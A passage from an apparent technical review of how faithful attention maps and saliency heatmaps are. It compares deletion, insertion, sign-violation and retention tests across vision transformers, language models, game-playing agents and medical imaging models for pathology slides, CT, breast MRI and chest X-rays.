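The attention map does worse than a random order in both versions, because its brightest region is evidence for "wolf". The example is deliberately unfavourable, and the attention order would have done well if the head had favoured "dog".

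Two related measures look at a chosen set of regions $R$ instead of a whole ranking. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when $R$ is missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only $R$ remains:

$$\text{comp}(R)=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{suff}(R)=p(x)-p(R\text{ alone}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the example, the head has a comprehensiveness of 0.52 − 0.88 = −0.36 and a sufficiency of 0.52 − 0.27 = 0.25. The collar is better on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and a sufficiency of −0.43.

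*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tests heatmaps for a sign-language classifier. They come from Grad-CAM, a saliency method that weights each feature of the convolutional grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted features and discards negative values. Over 200 test images, Grad-CAM clearly outperformed a random order, with a deletion area of 0.081 against 0.211 and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But the random order is a weak baseline, because random deletion scatters small holes over the picture and leaves the shape of the hand visible for a long time. Almost any map with a compact bright patch on the hand would probably beat it.

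Alongside deletion and insertion, *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a version of the test that tracks accuracy over a whole test set instead of the probability for one picture. One run removes the most important regions first, and another removes the least important first. A good map produces a wide gap between the two accuracy curves.

### Results for attention maps in vision transformers

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports a test of this kind on vision transformers, which cut a picture into 196 patches and process them with self-attention. The attention map came from rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers into a single map. The test zeroed patches one at a time. The score was the area under the curve when the least important patches were zeroed first minus the area when the most important were zeroed first, so a random ranking would score about zero.

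| Map | ImageNet | VOC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. AGCAM is another existing method, and BiCAM is the method the paper introduces. Rollout carried information about which patches mattered, but less than the other maps did, and the gap was large on VOC.

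*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports the opposite. A small vision transformer with attention rollout had the highest insertion area and less than half the deletion area of either of two families of convolutional networks. However, the models differed as well as the maps. The transformer's probability was near chance once 40% of the pixels were removed, which could mean that the map was good or that the transformer performs poorly when pixels are missing. Further tests on the transformer suggested that the attention map accounted for part of the gap.

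A model's confidence also affects these areas. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers with most of their parameters removed, training by distillation (copying the outputs of another model) raised the advantage over random maps in the insertion test by 0.05 at one level of pruning. But when the insertion area was divided by the model's confidence on the intact picture, distillation lowered the score. *Saliency-R1* (2026) corrects for confidence by rescaling each result so that the blank picture and the intact one mark the ends of the scale. Without such a correction, comparing maps from the same model is much safer than comparing maps from different models.

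Masking patches can also show that the encoder has moved information between them. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) gives each patch a score meant to show where the transformer's summary position "looks", though this score need not equal the attention weight. The high-scoring patches were mostly background. Masking up to 70% of the highest-scoring patches in the input didn't reduce ImageNet accuracy, and in one case accuracy rose by 1.2%. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into background patches during training. If so, a heatmap would be bright over the background even though the evidence came from the object.

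### Regions that count against the answer

A removal curve adds up many deletions, so it can look good even if removing the brightest region raises the probability. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) propose that in a faithful explanation, the size of each value must match the size of the region's effect, and its sign must show whether the region supports or suppresses the output.

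Their test checks the second requirement for the region with the largest value, ignoring signs when choosing it. It removes that region and computes the change in the probability of the original answer,

$$\Delta C=p(x)-p(x\text{ without the region}).$$

The explanation violates the requirement if it gives the region a positive value but the probability rises when the region is removed, or if it gives a negative value but the probability falls. Liu and colleagues average the results over three ways of removing a region: taking it out of the input sequence, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing its features with zeros.

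They applied the test to text classifiers and to visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question such as "What is on the plate?" and chooses an answer from a fixed list. This is close to image classification, but the relevant regions depend on the question. The two datasets were VQA 2.0, with 3,130 possible answers, and GQA, with 1,842. Two of the four visual models, StrongBaseline and BUTD, use ordinary soft attention over grid cells or detected objects. The other two, VisualBERT and LXMERT, are transformers.

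On VQA 2.0, raw attention violated the sign requirement in 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced this to 6%. The next table averages the violation rates over all datasets. The soft attention column includes text classifiers, but the transformers were tested only on visual questions.

| Explanation | Soft attention models | Transformers |
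|---|---|---|
| Random values | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% |

For transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random values at finding a region that supported the answer. It did carry information about the size of a region's effect, since the rank correlation between attention weights and measured effects was 0.36, compared with zero for random values.

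The algebra of the linear case showed that attention weights can't mark a region as evidence against the answer. Such regions can easily occur in visual question answering. If the model answers "donut", a region that looks partly like a bagel may get a high weight because it is relevant to the question, yet lower the probability of "donut". Liu and colleagues found many pictures in which the weights ranked regions well by the size of their effect, but the regions with the highest weights made the answer less likely. In their text example, raw attention gives positive values to both "good service" and "horrible garbage" in a negative review.

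But the sign is only part of why the gradient helps. Keeping only the gradient's sign lowered the violation rate on VQA 2.0 from 40% to 27%. Keeping only its size, which can't distinguish support from suppression, lowered the rate to 25%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a different region with a larger effect. The 27% rate also means that the brightest region on the attention map often had the wrong sign even with the gradient's sign attached.

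The test somewhat favours attention multiplied by the gradient. For a small weight $\alpha_i$, the effect of setting it to zero is approximately

$$\Delta C\approx \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_i},$$

which is exactly the value that this method assigns, and zeroing the weight is one of the three removal methods. The test also counts a rise of 0.001 in probability as a violation just as it counts a rise of 0.5. Even so, 40% is too high for anyone to assume that the brightest region supports the answer. The usual measures wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same sufficiency scores for samples with no violations as for samples with nothing else.

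### Training heatmaps with object outlines

Training can move a model's heatmap onto an object it missed. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents, using segmentation masks, which mark every pixel of an object. The paper uses "attention" to mean a Grad-CAM heatmap, not the weights of a soft attention layer, so its results are only indirect evidence about attention maps.

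At each training step, the method computes the heatmap for the correct class and takes its average value inside the mask, $\bar H_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $\bar H_{\text{out}}$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,(\bar H_{\text{out}}-\bar H_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the second term. The model thus learns to classify the picture and to produce a heatmap that covers the object.

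Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of network, three of them transformers or hybrids, on breast ultrasound images, 37 breeds of pets and 102 kinds of flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with Prior, which replaces the masks with heatmaps from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In the removal test, they set pixels to zero in order of their heatmap values. CAMAL's removal area was 39% smaller than Prior's, and its insertion area was 35.3% larger. Against ordinary training, the differences were 13.6% and 6.4%. The abstract's claim of an improvement of over 35% "compared to recent work" refers to Prior.

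These figures suggest that Prior's heatmaps were less faithful than those of models with untrained heatmaps. Training a heatmap to favour a region chosen in advance can evidently weaken its connection with the model's decision.

CAMAL raised accuracy, averaged over the six networks, from 80.0% with ordinary training to 85.5% on ultrasound, from 83.3% to 85.7% on pets, and from 93.6% to 95.2% on flowers. It was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin, and more accurate than Prior in only half. As with the text classifiers, classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different heatmaps. For the pet classifier based on a standard vision transformer, CAMAL and Prior reached accuracies of 85.5% and 85.9%, but their heatmaps overlapped the masks by 80.2% and 3.2%.

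CAMAL trains for overlap directly, so its high overlap is expected. Low overlap is also weak evidence of a bad map, because the measure compares only the brightest part of the heatmap with the whole object. A map that highlighted only a dog's ears would score badly even if the classifier had used only the ears.

The removal results are harder to interpret because a CAMAL heatmap covers most of the object. The test therefore deletes most of the object early, which would probably hurt any classifier. Hundal and colleagues don't report testing the ordinarily trained models on images with pixels deleted in the order of CAMAL's heatmaps, or with the masked object deleted first. Either test would have shown how much of the gain comes from covering the object and how much from a closer match between the map and the model. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with a random deletion order.

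The agents played four scenarios in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter *Doom*, ranging from shooting a single monster to dodging projectiles. An agent has no correct class, so the heatmap shows what affects its value estimate. The table compares CAMAL with ordinary training in the two settings:

| | Image classifiers | Game-playing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the heatmap explains | Score of the correct class | Value estimate |
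| Overlap with object masks | Higher in all 18 combinations | Higher overall, statistically significant |
| Removal area | 13.6% smaller | No test |
| Insertion area | 6.4% larger | No test |
| Performance | Accuracy higher in 16 of 18 combinations | Average reward higher, not statistically significant |

Hundal and colleagues didn't run the removal test on agents because an agent's output may depend on future states, which they think makes deleting parts of single frames less meaningful. This reason isn't convincing. The value estimate is a prediction about the future, but the network computes both it and the action probabilities from the four most recent frames. One could delete a monster from those frames and record how both outputs change. That wouldn't show how the deletion affects the rest of the game, but it would test whether the heatmap is faithful to the network's output at that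 moment. Without this test, the agents' results show only that their heatmaps fall on the right objects. Even a faithful heatmap for the value estimate wouldn't explain why the agent shot instead of moving left.

### Unnatural pictures and the choice of filler

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so researchers who remove a region have to fill it with something else, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy. The classifier probably wasn't trained on images altered this way. If a grey square covers a dog's head, the output may change because the image is unusual, not because the head is missing.

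Soft attention also assigns a weight to the filler. Suppose a grey square replaces the head in the dog-or-wolf photograph and receives the head's weight of 0.64. If the square's features favour neither class, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.52 to 0.67, so the attention map fails the first step of the removal test. If they resemble those of wolf fur and favour "wolf" by 2, the probability falls to 0.36 and the map passes. The result therefore depends on the filler, since the map, the model and the photograph are the same in both cases.

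Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found such reversals in practice. When they applied more than 15 saliency methods to a convolutional ImageNet classifier, the ranking of the methods in the deletion test depended heavily on the filler. The same was true for a vision transformer.

They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. If one pixel has a brightness of 0.1 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a brightness of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1, setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score five times as much for the first pixel. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input therefore get the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are set to zero, while the gradient alone gets it when they are replaced with uniform noise.

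The insertion test gave more stable rankings across 11 fillers than the deletion test, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a strength. An insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of filler, and 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the classifier's usual inputs, as measured in its own feature space. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a map makes the picture look normal. Most of the deletion score came from more natural pictures. None of the usual fillers both removed the information and kept the picture natural, and with most of them the classifier confidently assigned a class to a picture made entirely of filler.

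One alternative is to retrain the classifier on images with missing regions, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data, but this tests a different classifier from the one whose attention map needs checking. Models that pool separate patches are better suited to removal tests on tissue slides because they accept varying numbers of patches, so researchers can leave one out without replacing it with filler.

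Language models can also do without filler, because deleting words still leaves a sequence that the model can process. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used this to compare deletion with replacement. They took the 20% of words (strictly, tokens) with the highest attention and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples in the dataset. Then they measured how much of the original prediction survived:

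$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain 0.79 of the phrase's gain over the empty input. With filler words around them, the score is 0.61 and retention falls to 0.39. Because these numbers are hard to judge alone, Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same size and counted how many the attention map beat. They treat a win rate above 60% as faithful and one below 50% as worse than random.

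They tested seven language models on four English tasks. The table shows the attention map's win rate in some of them:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |

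Switching between deletion and replacement changed the verdict for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs from clearly faithful to worse than random. This was the largest gap, and most were much smaller. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the switch moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave the higher rate on short texts, with a median difference of 1.7 percentage points. Replacement usually gave the higher rate on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves the text badly damaged.

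Deletion produces broken sentences, and replacement can introduce words that support another label, so neither is clearly the right method. Basu and Chakraborty suggest using both and treating the result as strong only when the two methods agree, as they do for Qwen on sentence pairs. This seems sensible, although two flawed methods can agree by accident.

Attention did better in their comparison with random than it had in the earlier text experiments. With deletion, attention did worse than random in 4 of the 28 combinations. The gradient did worse than random in 14, often because it picked out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. They averaged attention over all the layers and heads of large transformers, so the result is weak evidence about a single pooling layer. It does show that a saliency map isn't automatically a better standard than the attention map. On sentence pairs,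 they also found no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as reasons.

### Criteria that prefer different explanations

Researchers who agree on a filler can still reach opposite verdicts by measuring different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. The last treats an explanation as a set of predictions about how the score will change:

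$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\text{predicted change}-\text{actual change}\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the average runs over a chosen set of changes to the input.

Their example has four features, and its scores can be rescaled into probabilities. The full input has a probability of 1.00. Deleting one feature at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Three explanations assign different values to the features, and the measures for sets of features use the two with the highest values:

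| Values for the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a probability of 0.05. The second ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and keeping only those two gives 0.35. The third picks two features that have little effect individually, but deleting both lowers the probability to 0.05. Because the features interact, no single list of values can describe all these effects.

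Infidelity is a poor criterion for raw attention weights because it treats them as predictions of changes in the score. The weights are positive and sum to a fixed total, so these predictions would nearly always be wrong. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are fairer because they use only the ranking of regions by weight.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because heatmaps are ambiguous, not because of measurement error. A heatmap might mean that the label depended on the bright regions, that those regions were enough to produce it, or that the brightness predicts the effect of small changes. Evaluators therefore need to justify their choice of criterion by how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues consider American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and find that this setting justifies some choices in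 the evaluation but leaves others open.

A developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on grass should test comprehensiveness by deleting the grass and checking whether the label changes. To find out whether the dog alone would have produced the label, the developer should test sufficiency by keeping only the dog. To find out why the classifier chose "dog" over "wolf", the developer should record the difference between the two scores in the removal test.

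## Evidence from medical imaging

Attention maps are the usual way to explain models that classify tissue slides. The slides that Hense and colleagues used contain about 10,000 patches on average, and some contain 24,000, but each slide has only one label. A pathologist who sees only the predicted label can't tell which patches led to it, and the attention weights suggest which ones did without extra computation.

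People use these maps for different purposes. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows a red and blue map of a lung cancer slide beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour, and suggests that these maps could direct pathologists to the critical regions. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes two other uses. Developers check whether a model relies on tissue features rather than differences in staining, and researchers look for unknown tissue patterns that predict a mutation or a patient's survival.

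A map can help a pathologist find a tumour if it is bright where the tumour is, but it can reveal that a classifier relies on staining only if it accurately reflects how the classifier reaches its decisions. Much of the medical evidence concerns only one of these properties.

### How a slide becomes a heatmap

An encoder, usually trained beforehand and left unchanged, produces a vector for each patch, and the attention layer assigns each vector a weight. To draw the map, software rescales the weights within the slide, converts them to colours and places each colour at its patch's position. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) uses the same scaling as Ilse and colleagues, setting the lowest weight in each slide to 0 and the highest to 1.

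Hense and colleagues instead clip extreme scores before colouring them. They take the range that contains the middle half of the scores, extend it by 1.5 times its width on each side, and give every score beyond either limit that limit's colour. Suppose the middle half of a slide's attention weights lies between 0.00004 and 0.00006. Every patch with a weight above 0.00009 then gets the deepest red, even if one of them holds half of the total, so very different weights can look equal. Scaling from lowest to highest can also mislead, by making nearly equal weights look very different.

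Some models can't concentrate their attention much. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that converts each patch's rating to a value between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so no patch can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. If 1,000 of a slide's 10,000 patches showed tumour, and the model gave them the highest possible rating and all the others the lowest, the tumour would still receive only 23% of the total weight. A map rescaled within the slide would show the tumour at full brightness and everything else as black, so readers could wrongly infer that the tumour received nearly all the weight. Printing the share of weight held by the brightest 1% of patches beside the map would prevent this misreading.

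### Removing patches from tissue slides

Hense and colleagues compared attention with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the class score one layer at a time. If $q_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives the relevance

$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}\,r_j .$$

In the linear case with no bias and with the attention weights held fixed, this rule assigns each patch exactly its contribution to the score, $\alpha_i(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$. Relevance propagation extends this division of the score to networks with more layers.

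They trained two kinds of model on four tasks: one with ordinary attention pooling, and a transformer whose attention map they computed by rollout. They ran the deletion test on every correctly classified slide, using the probability of the correct class. The table gives average deletion areas, where lower is better. "One patch alone" ranks patches by the model's output when given only that patch.

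| Task | Model | Random order | Attention | One patch alone | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | Pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| | Transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer subtype | Pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| | Transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours | Pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
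| | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | Pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| | Transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Relevance propagation did better than attention in every row, by between 0.14 and 0.46. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention is not faithful outside the simple task of tumour detection. This is somewhat stronger than their figures support, since attention also did much better than a random order on the TP53 task. However, a random order is a weak baseline on slides, because removing patches at random leaves the mixture of tissue about the same, so the weighted sum hardly changes until few patches are left.

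The Camelyon16 average probably combines two very different results. The areas for attention pooling have a standard deviation of 0.46 across slides. The maximum for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.65 is 0.48, so nearly every slide must have had an area close to 0 or 1. Removing the brightest patches could quickly change the prediction on the roughly 40% of slides that contain tumour, but removing patches from a slide of normal tissue should not make the model predict a tumour. If this explains the split, the average understates how well attention performs on slides with tumours.

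Hense and colleagues also trained models on a digit task that, unlike the earlier digit tasks, tests how explanations handle evidence against a bag's own label. The digits 4, 6 and 8 count as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones, so a 7 in a class 1 bag is evidence against the correct answer. Attention pooling classified the bags very well, with an AUC of 0.97. Its attention weights scored 0.45 for ranking supporting digits highest and refuting digits lowest, barely above the 0.42 for random scores. Relevance propagation scored 0.91.

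For example, the model classified one of their slides as uninfected, although it came from a tumour infected with HPV. Relevance propagation showed evidence for infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist then found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV. The attention map neither explained the wrong label nor separated the two areas. The pathologist's finding makes the relevance map plausible, but the evidence for its faithfulness to the model comes from the removal test.

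### A larger comparison on slides

Jamshidi Idaji and Hense's group extended the comparison to ten datasets, two encoders and three kinds of model, for a total of 60 combinations. Some models predicted a class, while others predicted a continuous quantity or a patient's risk of death. For every slide, the group removed 1% of the patches at a time, starting from the top of the ranking in one run and from the bottom in another, and scored each explanation by the area between the two resulting curves. They ranked six explanation methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7.

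Scoring each patch alone had the best average rank (1.8), followed by relevance propagation (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Attention and two simple gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Based on the size of the differences, attention was in the same group as the random order, although it was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call attention maps unfaithful in almost all cases.

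Ranking patches by the score the model gives each one alone worked much better than ranking them by attention weight, similar to the gradient ranking in Serrano and Smith's text experiments. The single-patch score ignores the attention weight because a pooling model that receives only one patch must give it a weight of 1. With a linear classifier, the class score is then $\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ plus the bias. This ranking can fail when the context matters. For the HPV slide, the transformer gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97 when it received that patch alone, although its score for the whole slide was close to zero.

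Attention maps are even harder to interpret when the model predicts a number rather than a class. One model estimated a score for defects in DNA repair, and its explanation was meant to show which tissue pushed the estimate above or below 42, a threshold used in clinics. The attention map for an example slide highlighted much the same structures as the better maps, but it couldn't show whether they raised or lowered the estimate.

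Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches keeps the input within the model's normal range, because slides naturally vary in size. Removal avoids the grey squares that cause problems in photographs, but not every reduced slide stays within that range. A slide with only its lowest-ranked 1% of patches may contain nothing but fat or stray background, unlike any slide in the training data. Using both removal orders helps only if such slides don't favour one method.

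Experiments that edit slides also provide evidence against treating attention as a measure of influence. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes HIPPO, a method that changes selected patches of a slide and tests how the prediction responds. Attention maps from models trained to detect breast cancer metastases often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. The models also sometimes missed small tumours, and non-tumour tissue could cause wrong predictions.

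Even a better ranking of patches does not show how the model combines them. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, make this objection to heatmaps in general and instead measure how closely a model follows human-readable rules. *ReaMIL* (2026) questions whether the patches with high attention would support the prediction alone, and measures how many selected patches a model needs to reach a confident diagnosis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes relevance propagation as still limited to research, and recommends checking its maps against other methods and with removal tests.

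### Finding the lesion without explaining the model

An attention map can locate disease without any connection to what the classifier used. The clearest example comes from Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026). In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, they studied more than 4 million slices from CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen. Each scan is a bag of slices with one label, such as whether there is any bleeding in the brain. Radiologists had also labelled every slice, but the models didn't see those labels in training.

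Harvey and his co-authors compared learned attention with a bell curve that ignores the images and is centred on the middle slice. They measured how often each ranks a slice with disease above one without. This measure depends only on the order of the slices, so in a 40-slice scan the bell curve ranks slice 20 first, then its neighbours, and so on outwards. The bell curve found diseased slices better than existing attention models, including transformers, because disease is more common in the middle slices.

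The bell curve would be the same for any classifier, so it can't show which slices a particular classifier used. If the curve can still locate lesions better than the attention weights do, then a high score for locating lesions isn't evidence that the weights are faithful to the classifier's decision. A low score is only weak evidence that they are unfaithful, because the classifier may have used slices that the radiologists didn't mark.

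Normal Guidance uses this prior knowledge to train attention. It calculates the mean slice position under the current attention weights and the variance around it,

$$m=\sum_j j\,\alpha_j,\qquad s^2=\sum_j j^2\alpha_j-m^2,$$

and builds a bell curve $\mathbf{r}$ with this mean and variance. The training loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_j r_j\log\frac{r_j}{\alpha_j},$$

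which penalises attention weights that differ from the curve. The centre can move from scan to scan, so the images still influence where the model attends. Guided models found diseased slices better than the fixed bell curve did, and their accuracy on whole scans remained competitive. On two of the datasets, they came within 0.03 of the AUC that Harvey and his co-authors estimated as the practical maximum for these designs, using the slice labels.

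The penalty can also steer attention away from the evidence. If a model divides its attention equally between lesions in slices 10 and 30, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. The bell curve peaks at slice 20, where there is no lesion, and gives it about 1.65 times the weight of either slice with a lesion. Harvey and colleagues use several attention heads with separate curves to reduce this problem. The guided weights still determine what enters the weighted sum, but they partly reflect a preference for smooth curves. Chraki and colleagues use a penalty in CAR-MIL that depends instead on the class scores.

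Hashimoto and his co-authors study the reliability of attention maps by testing statistically whether a highlighted patch differs from normal tissue. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because the model selects the patch using the same data that is being tested. Of 1,000 normal patches, about 50 would appear abnormal by chance in a test at the 5% level. If attention tends to select the most unusual patches, most of those it highlights could be among these 50.

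The method starts with the patches whose attention rating exceeds a fixed threshold. For each patch, it finds the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue and picks the most central of them as a reference. It then measures the distance between the patch and its reference and calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if there were no real difference. To correct for how the patch and reference were selected, the calculation considers only data for which the model would have selected the same pair, an approach called selective inference. On synthetic data and handwritten digits, the method kept the rate of false alarms at the intended level and detected real differences more often than a stricter version of the correction did. The method was also applied to pathology slides.

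A significant result means that the patch differs from similar normal tissue, not that it affected the label. A fold in the tissue or an unusual stain might also differ significantly, and a classifier might base its label on a patch that doesn't differ. The test can make an attention map more trustworthy as a list of places for a pathologist to inspect, but Hashimoto and his co-authors would need a removal test to show that the classifier relied on those places.

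### The breast MRI study

Research on scans has examined more closely how the test itself affects conclusions about attention. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 samples and tested it on 116. The model processes each slice separately, then combines the slices with another transformer. They compared two attention maps, one from the last layer and one from rollout, with five gradient-based methods. Because both attention maps describe single slices, they multiplied each slice's map by the attention that slice received when the model combined them.

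They ran deletion and insertion tests with four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from attending to the patch at all. With black patches, a random order had a deletion area of 0.355 and the best explanation 0.346, so the test could hardly tell them apart. With attention masking, the figures were 0.512 and 0.336. Poolpol and her co-authors attribute the poor separation under fixed colours to the unnatural images these create, and they used attention masking for the main comparison:

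| Explanation | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |

Both attention maps clearly beat the random order in the deletion test. They did worse than Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which adds gradients to the rollout calculation. But those two methods produce a separate map for each class, which attention doesn't. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and her co-authors averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using the size of the gradients but not their sign. Grad-CAM then did worse than attention on both tests, while gradient attention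 rollout did about the same as attention on deletion and slightly worse on insertion.

Much of the advantage of these methods therefore seems to come from knowing which class to explain. This is good evidence that attention maps reveal something about where the model gets its information, even though they can't explain why it chooses a class. The averaging may damage the gradient maps in other ways, and Poolpol and her co-authors don't claim it is the best way to remove class information.

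They also found pitfalls in summarising a test and in judging maps by eye. Grad-CAM was best at insertion, measured over the whole curve, but gradient attention rollout was best at deletion when they counted only the first 30% of the patches. For malignant cases, most methods highlighted the lesion, yet their removal scores differed considerably. For cases with no lesion, the two best methods had similar scores but noticeably different maps. A radiologist judging the maps by eye would have missed both the difference in scores for malignant cases and the similarity in scores for cases with no lesion.

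The classifier was right on only 57% of the test samples. A weak classifier's decisions can still be explained faithfully, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger one. Barekatain and Glocker (2025) had already tested explanations of vision transformers on two-dimensional medical images. According to Poolpol and colleagues, that study examined only two explanation methods, and its results, like theirs, favour Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout.

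### Vision-language models for chest X-rays

Medical vision-language models take an X-ray and a written question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and generate an answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited heatmaps for several vision-language models, including three versions of the medically trained MedGemma, the specialist model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. As controls, they used Grad-CAM heatmaps for two convolutional networks trained to classify chest X-rays.

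One check measured how well the brightest tenth of the attention map covered the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the relevant findings. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, and 0.052 for a box moved to a random distant position. The map therefore covered the true finding no better than it covered other parts of the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured how much of each heatmap fell inside radiologists' outlines of the disease. The best result for any vision-language model was about 21%, and the DenseNet, one of the control classifiers, also scored about 21%. The brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the outline for 37.5% of the images, compared with 42.9% for the attention map of one fine-tuned MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the controls as passing because their heatmaps matched the outlines significantly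 better than shuffled ones did, not because they covered the disease well.

The remaining check is the most relevant to faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered one at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell:

$$\delta=\text{margin}(\text{intact image})-\text{margin}(\text{patch covered}).$$

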